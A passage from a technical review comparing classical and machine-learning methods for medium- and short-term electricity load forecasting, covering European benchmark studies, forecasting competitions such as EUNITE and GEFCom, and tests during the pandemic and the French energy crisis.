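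ARIMA was especially vulnerable to this because its automatically chosen model for Montenegro, (1, 0, 1) × (0, 1, 0)₁₂, comes close to repeating last year's demand, as the South Australian model does. Its forecast for March 2014 was therefore roughly the demand of March 2013, including the doubling. ETS can average each month's seasonal effect over several years, so it doesn't have to repeat an abnormal month in full.

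The worst forecast error can be bounded using the kurtosis of the percentage errors, which is the average fourth power of the errors after standardisation. Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020), in *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM and Exponential Smoothing Model*, report a kurtosis of 119 for ARIMA and 13.5 for ETS. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The largest standardised error is at least the square root of the kurtosis, which is 10.9 for ARIMA. Since ARIMA's errors have a standard deviation of 13.6 points and a mean of 2.4, at least one monthly forecast was too high by about 150% or more. A similar calculation shows that no ETS error exceeded about 70%.

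There are 420 monthly errors, so this one month accounts for at least (150 − 70)/420 = 0.19 percentage points of the 0.60-point gap in MAPE between ARIMA and ETS. The month is probably from Montenegro's data, and the other abnormal month there would add to the effect.

Montenegro is not the only reason ARIMA did worse than ETS. It uses about 340 GWh a month and Germany about 43,700, so it hardly affects an RMSE averaged in gigawatt-hours. ARIMA's average RMSE is still higher, at 463 GWh compared with 375 for ETS, so ARIMA must have done worse in some large countries as well. Dudek and Pełka note that its forecasts for Germany and France were the least accurate of any method and that its forecast for Poland was far too high.

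### Automatic defaults and tuned rivals

Dudek and Pełka chose their ARIMA models with `auto.arima`, a routine in the statistical language R, at its default settings. The routine selected models without a seasonal difference for 21 of the 35 countries, including Germany, France and Poland. The French model, (1, 1, 0) × (1, 0, 0)₁₂, forecasts each monthly change largely as a fixed fraction of the change a year earlier. If that fraction is 0.8, a rise of 1,000 GWh from November to December leads to a forecast rise of about 800 GWh the following year, so the yearly cycle flattens in the forecast.

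An analyst who plotted French demand would probably have taken a seasonal difference, as Eshragh and colleagues did in every Australian state. That might not have lowered the error in 2014, but the 5.65% error came from the default routine, and a SARIMA model checked by an analyst could do better or worse.

ETS also ran on its defaults, while the researchers tuned their own methods for each country. They tried pattern lengths from 3 to 24 months and a range of bandwidths, and chose among them by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. For the LSTM, they tuned only the number of hidden units, again for each country, and left everything else at the software's defaults. The chosen number ranges from 1 in Italy to 200 in France and Slovenia, which suggests that noise had a large influence on the choice.

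The LSTM also had little data for its size. A network with 100 hidden units has about 41,000 weights, and the researchers trained a separate one on each country's history, which was sometimes only 48 months long. *Pattern-based Long Short-term Memory for Mid-term Electrical Load Forecasting* (Pełka and Dudek, 2020), by the same researchers, shows how much changes to training and data preparation can help. Averaging the forecasts of 100 training runs lowered the LSTM's MAPE from 6.11% to 5.69%. Training it on patterns, with ETS used to forecast the level and spread, gave 5.19%, and doing both gave 4.99%. These changes moved the LSTM from clearly behind ETS to slightly ahead of it with the same type of network, although the improved method included ETS.

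### N-BEATS and its loss function

Oreshkin and colleagues handled the short histories differently, training one global model on all 35 countries. Their network, N-BEATS, takes the latest twelve months of demand and forecasts the next twelve all at once.

1. Divide the twelve inputs by the largest of them, so that large and small countries are on the same scale.
2. Pass them through a block of three layers with 512 units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero.
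3. Let the block output two things: a twelve-month forecast and a "backcast", which reconstructs part of the input.
4. Subtract the backcast from the input, replace negative values with zero and pass the remainder to the next block.
5. After three blocks, add up their forecasts and multiply by the number from step 1.

In symbols, with x̂ᵣ as the backcast and ŷᵣ as the forecast of block r,

xᵣ₊₁ = max(0, xᵣ − x̂ᵣ) and ŷ = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + ŷ₃

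The second block therefore works on what the first left unexplained, much like each new tree in gradient boosting. Here the three blocks share one set of weights.

The network is very large for this dataset. Its layers contain about 544,000 weights, while the 35 training histories contain about 5,500 monthly values. These values yield about 4,700 overlapping training examples, each pairing twelve months of input with the following twelve months as output. To limit overfitting, Oreshkin and colleagues averaged the forecasts of 64 networks, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The standard deviation of MAPE was 0.21 percentage points between single networks and only 0.03 between groups of 64.

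They also changed the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A network trained on plain MAPE may forecast too high or too low on average, so they weighted the two kinds of error differently. For one month, their pinball-MAPE loss is

200 τ (y − ŷ)/y if the forecast ŷ is at or below the actual value y

200 (1 − τ) (ŷ − y)/y if the forecast is above it

With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary MAPE. They chose τ = 0.35 because it gave the smallest average bias in 2013, their validation year. A forecast 1% too high is then penalised by 1.3 and a forecast 1% too low by 0.7, which pushes the network towards lower forecasts. They chose the other settings by MAPE in 2013, from a search grid that covered the network's size, input length and training details.

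### How large is the lead of N-BEATS?

N-BEATS had a MAPE of 3.78% in 2014, the lowest of the eleven methods. The table shows how many percentage points higher the other methods' MAPEs were, with 99% intervals.

| Rival | Difference in MAPE | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.33 | 1.73 to 2.98 |
| ARIMA | 1.87 | 1.01 to 3.10 |
| ETS | 1.27 | 0.81 to 1.76 |
| Kernel regression with ETS | 0.59 | 0.11 to 1.14 |

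Oreshkin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They resampled the differences in error between two methods 100,000 times, with replacement, and averaged each resample. The spread of these averages indicates how much the difference depends on which errors happened to be in the original sample. No interval includes zero, so they conclude that N-BEATS was significantly more accurate than every method they compared it with.

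This calculation treats the errors as independent, but they are related. If a method misjudges a country's load level for 2014, it is wrong in the same direction for most of the year, and errors in neighbouring countries are related too. If the errors contained only as much information as half as many independent errors, the intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide. The lead over the kernel hybrid would then no longer be significant at this level, but the leads over ARIMA and ETS still would be. Resampling errors from 2014 also cannot be used to determine what would have happened in 2015.

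The size of N-BEATS's lead also depends on the error measure. Its MAPE was 14% lower than the kernel hybrid's, but its RMSE was only 3% lower (310 against 321 GWh) and its median error only 0.13 percentage points lower (2.55% against 2.68%). Most of its MAPE advantage over the hybrid must therefore come from a limited number of large errors. N-BEATS was also trained to minimise MAPE, apart from the tilt, whereas the coefficients of ARIMA and ETS were fitted by other criteria. Its lead over those two is more robust, with an RMSE 33% lower than ARIMA's and 17% lower than ETS's.

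The tilt in the loss function may have suited 2014. All the methods forecast too high on average that year, ETS by 1.0%, ARIMA by 2.4% and N-BEATS by 0.3%. A mild winter or a weak economy can cause errors like these in many countries at once. Leaning towards low forecasts makes a method more accurate in such a year, but would make it less accurate in a cold one. Oreshkin and colleagues properly chose the tilt without looking at 2014, but they chose it from one year and tested it on one other. Great Britain is a small example of the risk. Demand there rose unexpectedly in 2014 after several years of decline, every method forecast too low, and N-BEATS was among the least accurate, with a MAPE of 8.1%.

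N-BEATS was the best of the eleven methods in 16 of the 35 countries. That is a good result among so many methods, but another method did better in the other 19 countries.

### Later work on the same data

Dudek, Pełka and Smyl combined ETS with an LSTM and estimated both together. Each country has its own smoothing coefficients and seasonal terms, but all countries share the LSTM's weights. The LSTM learns from series with the level and season removed. Smyl had won a large forecasting competition in 2018 with a model of this type, and the team developed the network's structure on 48,000 monthly series from that competition. The combined model's MAPE for 2014 was 4.48%, far below the 6.11% of the LSTM trained one country at a time, but slightly above the 4.37% of the much simpler kernel hybrid.

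In *Enhanced N-BEATS for Mid-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Kasprzyk, Pełka and colleagues (2024) modified the block structure of N-BEATS and added a squared-error term to its pinball-MAPE loss function. They report that their model had the lowest MAPE, the lowest RMSE and the least scattered errors of the methods they compared. The added term should help reduce large errors, which the original loss penalised no more heavily per percentage point than small ones.

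One earlier result conflicts with the claim that N-BEATS was the best network of 2020. Pełka and Dudek reported an RMSE of 284 GWh for their averaged pattern-based LSTM, compared with 310 GWh for N-BEATS, and Oreshkin and colleagues did not include that version in their comparison. But the 284 GWh figure is doubtful, because averaging the runs supposedly lowered the RMSE by 22% when their forecasts varied by only 1 to 2%, too little for such a gain. Pełka and Dudek may have calculated the RMSE differently with and without averaging.

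The four studies from 2020 all use 2014 as their only test year and share the same ARIMA forecasts, so their agreement that ARIMA is weak counts as a single finding. *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (2024) uses newer data, hourly load from 35 European countries from 2016 to 2018, but its forecasts are short-term, so it does not extend the twelve-month test. Repeating the monthly comparison for later years would be fairly easy, since ENTSO-E has continued to publish load data.

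### An additive model tested from many dates

Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, tested year-ahead forecasts of hourly load in 24 European countries, using data from January 2015 to February 2024. They drew 100 forecast dates at random from a span of about four years. At each date, they fitted every model to the previous four years of data and forecast every hour of the next 52 weeks. The forecasts cover 2019 to early 2024, including the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

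Their own model is a GAM, and they build each forecast in three stages.

1. They forecast temperature, averaged over a country's five largest cities, from the time of day and the time of year. Apart from a short-lived correction for recent weather, this amounts to assuming normal temperatures.
2. They fit a first GAM to load, with curves for smoothed temperature, the hour of the day, week and year, and individual holidays. They average what is left over by week and apply ETS to it, which yields a slowly moving level and a yearly pattern.
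3. They fit a second GAM that includes these two terms, add an autoregressive model for the remaining errors and forecast load.

These forecasts are ex ante, so they help to settle whether temperature is useful a year ahead, which the Australian study left open. Compared with using no temperature data, using normal temperatures lowered the GAM's mean absolute error by 15% in France, 5% in Germany and 8% in total across the 24 countries. France has the most to gain because it heats largely with electricity. These gains are far smaller than the 38 to 59% that the Australian model gained from recorded weather.

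The ten competing models included two naive forecasts, three linear regressions, a neural network with one hidden layer, and a method that forecasts the seasonal patterns naively and the rest of the series with ETS. Two others were versions of the GAM with simpler temperature forecasts. None was a SARIMA model. Hourly load has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, but a SARIMA model handles only one seasonal cycle, and a yearly one would require a lag of 8,760 hours.

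The table gives the mean absolute errors in gigawatts for selected methods.

| Method | France | Germany | Sum of 24 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM without the ETS terms | 3.53 | 2.40 | 16.07 |
| Full GAM | 3.76 | 2.32 | 16.77 |
| Neural network | 3.74 | 2.77 | 17.58 |
| Same hour one year earlier | 4.54 | 3.34 | 20.52 |
| Naive seasonal patterns with ETS | 4.84 | 3.34 | 22.75 |
| Best linear regression | 5.60 | 7.68 | 37.89 |

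The full GAM's total error was 5% lower than the network's and 18% lower than the naive forecast's. The GAM was more accurate than the network in 15 countries and less accurate in 8, and they tied in Sweden. Germany accounts for more than half of the difference between their total errors, because large countries carry the most weight in the sum. In France, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

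The network had less information because it received temperature, the calendar and holidays but no past load, so it had no direct way to follow a change in the level of demand. Its hidden layer also had only about half as many units as the network had inputs. The GAM without the ETS terms is a fairer comparison because its only additional information is the short-term autoregressive correction, and it beat the network in all 24 countries. This is good evidence that a carefully built additive model can beat a small neural network at this horizon, but not that it can beat gradient boosting, N-BEATS or a larger network with past load among its inputs.

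A GAM is classical only in the broad sense. The method closest to the narrow sense, which combined naive seasonal patterns with ETS, was less accurate than the network and even than repeating last year's load, but this ETS method had no temperature or holiday data.

Speed gives little reason to choose one method over another, because all three are fast enough for a forecast that a company makes once a month. On an ordinary laptop, the GAM took 4 to 5 seconds to fit four years of hourly data and forecast a year, the network took 7 to 9 seconds, and the naive forecast took less than a tenth of a second.

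### Many countries, few years

The European studies make it less likely that a method looks good only because of one region's peculiarities. They also let readers see which countries most affect an average, such as Montenegro in the monthly data and Germany in the hourly data. Adding countries does much less to average out a shock that affects all of them at once. For this reason, *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024), a follow-up to the GAM study, models the 24 countries jointly.

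A single test year can change how models rank, as happened during the pandemic. Load fell sharply during the lockdowns of spring 2020 and soon recovered, but the full GAM, when fitted at that point, projected the low level forward for a year. In France, these few forecast dates raised the full GAM's average error above that of the version without the ETS terms. In Germany, the full model also did badly that spring but still had the lower average error over all 100 dates. A researcher who tested only forecasts made in spring 2020 would have rejected the ETS terms in both countries.

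No comparable shock is known to have distorted 2014, but the monthly studies tested only that year, so they cannot show whether their ranking is stable. There are plausible reasons, unrelated to the year, why the separately trained LSTM did poorly and why combining ETS with pattern matching helped. But the leading methods differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and their exact order could easily change with the next winter.

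## Forecasting competitions and forecasts in operation

A forecasting competition avoids some of the problems of the studies discussed so far. The organisers give every team the same data and withhold the outcomes, so no team can adjust its method to fit the test period. Each team also has an incentive to tune its own method well, whereas researchers who propose a new method in a paper often tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022) make a similar case for the competition they organised in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*. They add that many load forecasting papers cannot be replicated because the researchers did not publish their data or settings.

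But competitions rank teams, and a team's result depends on its skill as well as its method. Hong, who has organised several load competitions, entered the students of his energy analytics class in a contest run by the British supplier RWE npower, and they took two of the top three places (Hong, 2016). He also quotes a leading entrant in another contest, who built a regression largely from Hong's benchmark model and papers. When regressions win, one laboratory's expertise may be part of the reason.

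Luck also affects who wins. If 20 equally good teams had scores that differed only by independent chance, the best score would be almost two standard deviations better than the average. A method that many teams choose also has more chances to win.

### EUNITE 2001: daily peaks a month ahead

In 2001 EUNITE, a European research network for "intelligent technologies", ran one of the earliest competitions and one of the closest to medium-term forecasting. Teams had to forecast the peak load of each day of January 1999 in eastern Slovakia. They had half-hourly loads for 1997 and 1998, daily temperatures and the dates of holidays, but not the weather of January 1999. *Soft-computing techniques for time series forecasting* (Rojas and Pomares, 2004) reports that 56 competitors from 21 countries registered. The best three entries did as follows.

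| Place | Method | MAPE | Largest error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support vector machine | 1.98% | 51.4 |
| 2 | Adaptive logic network, which joins many local linear fits | 2.14% | 40.0 |
| 3 | Average of the two previous Januaries | 2.49% | 60.5 |

The winners, Chen, Chang and Lin (2004), in *Load Forecasting Using Support Vector Machines*, used a machine-learning method that ignores small errors. A support vector machine for regression chooses the function f that minimises

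½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| − ε), with f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

Here φ turns the inputs into a large set of features, and w and b are the coefficients. An error smaller than ε adds nothing to the objective, and a larger one adds an amount proportional to the excess. The first term penalises complicated functions, and C sets the balance between that penalty and the errors. With Chen and colleagues' choice of φ, the forecast is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves centred on past days. It therefore relies on days that resemble the target day, much as kernel regression does in the European studies.

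Their inputs were the peaks of the previous seven days and the day of the week. They trained only on January to March and October to December, because summer load behaved differently. To forecast as far as 31 January, they used each day's forecast as an input for the next day's.

Chen and colleagues left temperature out because they would have had to forecast it too. After the competition they tried again with the actual temperatures of January 1999, but the model without temperature was still more accurate. In a similar test on August 1998, adding actual temperatures made no difference, with a MAPE of 2.47% either way. They conclude that temperature may not be useful for forecasts of this kind. Two years of data are too few to support that as a general rule, because a model can easily misestimate the effect of temperature from two winters.

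The third-placed entry is the most informative for comparing the two families. It averaged the loads of January 1997 and January 1998, after shifting the dates to align the days of the week. This is hardly more than a seasonal naive forecast, yet it beat nearly all the other entries. The winner's MAPE was half a percentage point lower, a 20% reduction, which is about 4 MW on peaks of around 750 MW. This difference comes from one month of forecasts made from one origin.

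Chen and colleagues also tried neural networks on the same task. With tuned settings, the MAPE was 5.73% with temperature as an input and 7.8% without it. Default settings gave 3.63% and 4.94%. One tuned network forecast the same value for every day and had a MAPE of 3.79%, better than the other tuned versions. They attribute the poor results to the difficulty of choosing settings and their own inexperience with neural networks. Using the same data, they produced both the best entry and several forecasts that were less accurate than an average of two Januaries' loads.

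None of the top three entries was a SARIMA model. But EUNITE had invited "intelligent" methods, so few specialists in classical methods probably entered.

### The Global Energy Forecasting Competitions

Hong and his collaborators organised three larger competitions, known as GEFCom. In 2012 the task was to predict the hourly load of 20 zones of an American utility, and their total, from temperatures at 11 weather stations and the calendar. The load history ran from January 2004 to June 2008. Teams had to forecast the first week of July 2008 without knowing its weather. They also had to "backcast" several weeks that the organisers had removed from the history.

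Hong (2013), in *GEFCom2012 winners*, lists four winning load teams, and their methods come from both families and the ground between them.

1. Charlton and Singleton (2014), in *A refined parametric model for short term load forecasting*, used multiple linear regression.
2. Lloyd (2014), in *GEFCom2012 hierarchical load forecasting*, used gradient boosting and Gaussian processes, a method that estimates a curve together with its uncertainty. He made few adjustments specific to electricity.
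3. Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude (2014), in *GEFCom2012*, used semi-parametric models, chiefly a GAM.
4. Ben Taieb and Hyndman used their boosted additive model.

Charlton and Singleton's error score, a weighted RMSE, was 67,214, which is 30% lower than the 95,588 of the organisers' benchmark. That benchmark was itself a linear regression, so the whole 30% came from better use of one type of model. Their starting equation was

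load = α₁ + α₂d + α₃T + α₄Td + α₅T² + α₆T²d

where T is temperature and d is the number of days since the start of the data. The squared term lets both heat and cold raise the load, and the terms with d let this response change over the years. They then improved the model step by step and recorded how much each step lowered the score.

| Step | Reduction in score |
|---|---|
| Initial regression in place of the benchmark | 11,226 |
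| Gradual change within seasons, and four seasons instead of two | 6,725 |
| Smoother temperature forecast | 3,541 |
| Correction for recent over- or underestimation | 3,090 |
| Treating some public holidays as weekend days | 2,898 |
| Several weather stations per zone, removal of outliers | 1,021 |

The last four rows add up to 10,550 points, or 37% of the total improvement, and a team could have made any of those changes with a neural network or boosted trees. One of them, the smoother temperature forecast, gained 3,541 points by itself. It came from averaging past years' temperatures over 25 days on either side of each date, instead of 10, to estimate the temperature of the forecast week.

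The winning model was also more complex than the term "linear regression" suggests. It used a separate equation for each combination of zone, hour, season and type of day, 3,840 in all. Each equation could combine five weather stations, with nine coefficients per station. The full model therefore had up to about 170,000 coefficients, though estimating them all took only six minutes on a laptop.

Two features of the 2012 competition made it less realistic than forecasting in operation. In the backcasting part, teams knew the load both before and after each gap. Charlton and Singleton used this to scale each backcast by the ratio of actual to predicted load over the 14 days on both sides. Teams also saw a public score for their submissions during the competition, and Charlton and Singleton generally kept a refinement only if it improved this score. Two late changes improved the public score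 but worsened the final score by 127 points. The harm was small in this case, but a team that selects changes this way can fit its model to the leaderboard.

In 2014 the task became probabilistic, and teams had to give a range of possible loads with their probabilities for each hour of the coming month. The organisers scored these forecasts by pinball loss, the measure that the N-BEATS researchers later adapted. Teams using GAMs took the top two places, as Zimmermann and Ziel note, and at least one of them combined several additive models into a mixture.

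The 2017 competition attracted more than 300 people from over 30 countries, according to *GEFCom2017 hierarchical probabilistic load forecasting* (Hong, 2019). Entrants again had to submit probabilistic forecasts, now for regions nested within larger regions. No single family of models dominated the top places. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (De Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) reports that both neural networks and parametric regressions ranked highly.

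In all three competitions the organisers released the data in blocks, so teams could not use the previous day's load. This made the task closer to medium-term forecasting, even though the data were hourly, and favoured models that describe the effects of weather and the calendar well.

Hong (2016), in *GEFCom2012 load forecasting data*, offers the complete 2012 data for download, including the loads the organisers had withheld, and invites researchers to compare their results with published ones. Such comparisons are useful but weaker evidence than the original ranking, because researchers can see the outcomes before choosing a method.

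### M4, M5 and the claim that simple methods win

The load competitions took place during a wider argument about whether simple forecasting methods are as accurate as complex ones. Since the 1980s, the M competitions have tested methods on large collections of series, mostly from business and economics. Forecasters long cited them as evidence that simple statistical methods are at least as accurate, but this was always disputed. Rojas and Pomares describe an early study of 104 series from the first M competition in which neural networks did significantly better than traditional methods on monthly and quarterly data, and about equally well on annual data.

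The M4 competition in 2018 weakened the claim further. The winner, Smyl, combined Holt–Winters smoothing with a recurrent network, so the win can't be credited to either family alone. N-BEATS, a purely neural method, later improved on that result by 3%, according to *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023), but the outcomes were public by then. In the 2020 M5 competition, gradient-boosted trees dominated in forecasting daily retail sales, and Farrokhabadi and colleagues note that all the top teams combined several models.

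M5 had tens of thousands of related series, which is ideal for a global model. A utility with one load series and five winters of data lacks that advantage, so the old claim may still hold there even though it failed for retail sales.

### A city's load after the first lockdowns

Farrokhabadi and colleagues designed their competition around the pandemic. Teams had to forecast the hourly load of an undisclosed city, which averaged 1.1 gigawatts, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The data began in March 2017 and included observed and forecast weather. The test period ran for 30 days, from 18 January to 16 February 2021. Teams submitted one forecast a day and then received the next day's data, much as an operator would.

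Of 239 registered teams, 37 entered the test period and 20 finished. The leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists these mean absolute errors for the top five: 10.84 MW for de Vilmarest and Goude, 11.85 for Peng, 11.89 for Ziel, 12.28 for a team that used gradient boosting and 12.32 for a team that used a deep residual network. The winners' error was 8.5% lower than Peng's, a difference of about 0.1% of the city's load.

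Only nine teams significantly beat the benchmark, a persistence forecast that repeated the load of the latest complete day of the same type. The organisers also tested whether the differences between teams could be due to chance. De Vilmarest and Goude were significantly better than every other team, but the differences among the teams in second to fifth place were not significant. Those four teams' entries include the boosted trees, the deep network and Ziel's mixture of mainly statistical models, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021). The results therefore do not justify ranking these three approaches.

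De Vilmarest and Goude began with ordinary models: an autoregression on past loads, a linear regression, a GAM, random forests and a small neural network. They trained these on data up to the start of 2020. Then they let the coefficients of all but the random forests drift over time with a state-space model:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + noise with covariance Q

yₜ = θₜ·xₜ + noise with variance σ²

Here θₜ contains the coefficients on day t, and xₜ contains the inputs for the regression, the values of the fitted curves for the GAM, and the outputs of the last hidden layer for the neural network. The Kalman filter revises θ after each new observation, in proportion to the latest forecast error.

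The ratio of Q to σ² controls how fast the model adapts. In the simplest case, x is just the number 1 and θ is the level of the load. The filter then settles into simple exponential smoothing, with

α = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2, where q = Q/σ²

If q is 0.25, α is about 0.39, and after a sudden, lasting fall in load the model adjusts for 92% of the drop within five days. If Q is zero, old data never lose weight and α shrinks towards zero. The winners thus applied an idea from classical smoothing to several kinds of model, including a neural network.

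The table gives mean absolute errors in megawatts from their experiments. In every case they also corrected the forecasts with an autoregression on the latest hourly errors.

| Model | Early 2020, fixed coefficients | Early 2021, fixed coefficients | Early 2021, fast-drifting coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| GAM | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
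| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The days of 2020 and 2021 differed in how hard they were to forecast, so errors are comparable only within a column. Before the pandemic, the autoregression was the worst of the four models because it used no weather data. A year later it was the best of the models with fixed coefficients because it followed recent load, while the regression and the GAM still relied on consumption patterns from before the lockdowns. Once the coefficients could change over time, the regression was the most accurate and the autoregression the least. This change halved the regression's error, a far larger effect than the differences among the three adapted models that used weather data.

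The adapted regression alone, at 11.2 MW, would have taken second place. But this was the best of 28 variants, and de Vilmarest and Goude could not have known in advance which one to pick. They instead combined the variants' forecasts, weighting each by its past performance at that hour of the day, which gave 10.9 MW.

Their account of the competition also shows how much a result can depend on work that has little to do with the method. The temperature forecasts that the organisers supplied had an average error of 3.0 °C, compared with 2.1 °C from reusing the latest available temperature for the same hour. De Vilmarest and Goude corrected the forecasts statistically and reduced the error to 1.7 °C. They also kept changing their procedure during the test, dropped two models after finding a bug, and for one day relied on a single model that had recently done well. If they had kept their first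 version, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW.

Three of the best four teams combined models. According to TEPCO's *Prize Winner Comments from Judging Committee*, Toshiba won the Japanese utility's contest with ensemble learning, which combines models, and weather forecasts from several places. Combined models need not favour either the classical or the machine learning family, since they can include both.

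Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, later reran the task with their own adaptive additive model and reached an error of 9.9 MW, 9% lower than the winners'. However, they already had access to the outcomes. A direct translation of the winning model into their framework gave 10.5 MW, and the rest of the gain came from their own choice of inputs and settings.

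### A year ahead with the weather supplied

A 2025 challenge using data from the Californian utility PG&E set a longer task. Teams received two years of hourly load, with temperature and sunshine from five sites, and had to predict the load for a third year, given that year's weather. The predictions were therefore ex post with respect to weather. For each day they predicted, teams could use weather data only up to and including that day.

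Roy, Pyltsov and Hu (2025), in *IISE PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge 2025*, describe one entry. They compressed the ten weather series into one temperature index and one sunshine index and trained a separate model for each hour of the day. Among twelve types of model, XGBoost had the lowest errors. The others included piecewise linear and polynomial regressions, an LSTM, several transformers (networks that weigh all parts of a sequence against each other) and a pretrained model.

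Roy and colleagues calculated this ranking on the two training years, so it is not a result of the competition. They trained on each year to predict the other, and also used cross-validation. The ranking is not a fair test of deep learning either. A model for a single hour of the day, trained on one year, has only 365 examples, and without load history, recurrent networks and transformers lack the inputs they use best. The ranking does support boosted trees for utilities in the same position, with very little data and known weather.

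The two years also differed in peak load, which was 4,397 in the first and 3,808 in the second (in the utility's undisclosed units), and in how winter load responded to cold. Training on one year and testing on the other gives only two test years.

### The pandemic and the French energy crisis

Outside competitions, researchers have used sudden changes in demand to see which methods fail. Pelekis and colleagues compared three deep networks for forecasting Portugal's national load a day ahead in 15-minute steps. They trained the networks on data from 2009 to 2017, chose settings using 2018 data and tested on 2019 data. N-BEATS had a MAPE of 2.00%, an LSTM 2.09% and a temporal convolutional network 2.24%. The convolutional network slides a small set of weights along the series, with gaps that widen from layer to layer to cover a whole week.

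The choice of settings mattered as much as the type of network. Errors for the six versions of the LSTM ranged from 2.09% to 2.57%, a wider gap than that between the best LSTM and the best network of either other type. The baseline, which groups past days into clusters and looks for matching sequences, had an error of 3.33%. The researchers updated the networks with each day's actual load but could not do so for the baseline, so the comparison overstates the advantage of deep learning. They tested no SARIMA or exponential smoothing model and gave no method any weather data.

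Pelekis and colleagues then added a year of training data and tested the best version of each network on 2020. Errors rose clearly in spring and summer. During the lockdown, N-BEATS and the LSTM lost the most accuracy, and the convolutional network lost much less. The researchers suggest that this is because the convolutional network had fitted the earlier years less closely. That is plausible, but with data from only one lockdown in one country, the difference could also be luck.

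*Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) also reports that a plain neural network and two recurrent ones performed comparably. Better data helped more than the choice of network. The researchers added figures on people's movements and trained the networks on extra weekend data from before the lockdowns, because a weekday under lockdown resembles a weekend. For the same reason, De Vilmarest and Goude included a GAM that treated every day as a Saturday.

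Doumèche and colleagues tested SARIMA, among other models, on French electricity demand during the 2022 energy crisis. Demand that winter was about 10% below its historical trend, after prices reached a record. The models were trained on data since 2013 and forecast demand a day ahead from September 2022 to February 2023.

| Method | MAPE, all days | MAPE, without holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Same time on the previous day | 5.5% | 5.0% |
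| GAM | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Random forest | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| SARIMA | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Random forest with bootstrap | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Dynamic Kalman model | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Adaptive additive model | 1.5% | 1.2% |

SARIMA performed well here, with a lower MAPE than the standard random forest and the same MAPE as the modified one. The MAPEs have standard deviations of about 0.2 percentage points, so the gaps between the non-adaptive models are small. The order of SARIMA and the GAM reverses by RMSE, which is 2.4 GW and 2.3 GW respectively.

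The gap between the adaptive models and the rest is much larger. The last row is the researchers' own proposal, in which each curve of an additive model can slowly grow or shrink:

load = h₀(t) + Σ (1 + hⱼ(t)) gⱼ(xⱼ) + error

The curves gⱼ are estimated from data from the years before the crisis, and the factors hⱼ adapt to recent data. Doumèche and colleagues used the first lockdown to set how fast the factors could change, reasoning that one break in demand is the best guide to another. The model without these factors had a MAPE of 3.0%, so adaptation halved its error, as it had for the regression in the city competition.

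Whether a method adapted therefore mattered more in these tests than whether it was classical or machine learning. But all the tests were for a day or two ahead, and adaptation helps at that range because the error in one forecast is known almost at once and can be used to correct the next. A forecast for a whole year can't be corrected this way. The year-ahead GAM in the European study adapted to the low load of spring 2020, and its forecasts became worse because the low level did not last.

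### What operators use

Some operators describe their methods in detail. Cancelo, Espasa and Grafe describe the system used by the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica de España. It has one model for daily load and 24 hourly models that share a common structure. The operator uses the daily model for forecasts several days ahead and the hourly models for the next day. Several competition entries split the day in the same way, including Charlton and Singleton's regression and de Vilmarest and Goude's mixture. Splitting the day lets the effect of temperature differ between, for example, 3 a.m. and 6 p.m.

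Cancelo and colleagues assess the system by the errors in its real-time forecasts from 2006, broken down by day of the week, time of year and type of day. They also examine how errors in the temperature forecast affect load forecasts several days ahead. Such a record is good evidence of practical accuracy, but it cannot show whether another method would have done better, because the operator ran only one system.

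Researchers can compare their models with operators' forecasts where these are published, as European rules require. Zimmermann and Ziel found that their year-ahead GAM was about as accurate as the operators' day-ahead forecasts in a quarter of the 24 countries studied. Day-ahead forecasts should be far more accurate than those issued as much as a year ahead, so this result may reflect weak published forecasts in those countries as much as a strong GAM. Beating an operator's published forecast is therefore not always a demanding test.

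Operators have to consider costs that competitors can ignore. Farrokhabadi and colleagues point out that every model in a large mixture takes staff time and computing to maintain. Doumèche and colleagues cite an estimate that reducing the error by 1% saves a utility several hundred thousand dollars per gigawatt of peak demand. If this means one percentage point, the winners' 0.1-point advantage over second place in the city competition would be worth tens of thousands of dollars, which could easily be less than the cost of maintaining the 72 models they used. But the organisers add that a mixture may be worth the expense as insurance against sudden changes.

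For forecasts of months to years, the main concern is often a change that does not yet appear in the data. In the 2012 competition, for example, load in one of the 20 zones suddenly rose to about 2.8 times its previous level at the start of 2008 and stayed there, probably because the utility had redrawn the zone's boundary. Charlton and Singleton's correction for the latest 14 days handled this so well that no special adjustment improved on it, but they were forecasting July, six months after the jump. A SARIMA or neural network forecast made in December 2007 would have missed the jump unless someone had told the forecaster about the new boundary.

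A large new data centre creates the same problem. The accuracy of ERCOT's long-term forecasts therefore depends partly on whether the large customers expected by transmission companies build on time and use as much power as they requested, and no time-series model can learn that from past load.

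## Benchmarks that include pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained forecasting models are another option when the load history is short, because they have already learned patterns from other series. In two benchmarks from 2026, the best pretrained models forecast load one to three days ahead more accurately than tuned boosted trees and most neural networks trained on local data. Neither benchmark included SARIMA or exponential smoothing, or tested forecasts months ahead.

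### How a pretrained model forecasts an unfamiliar series

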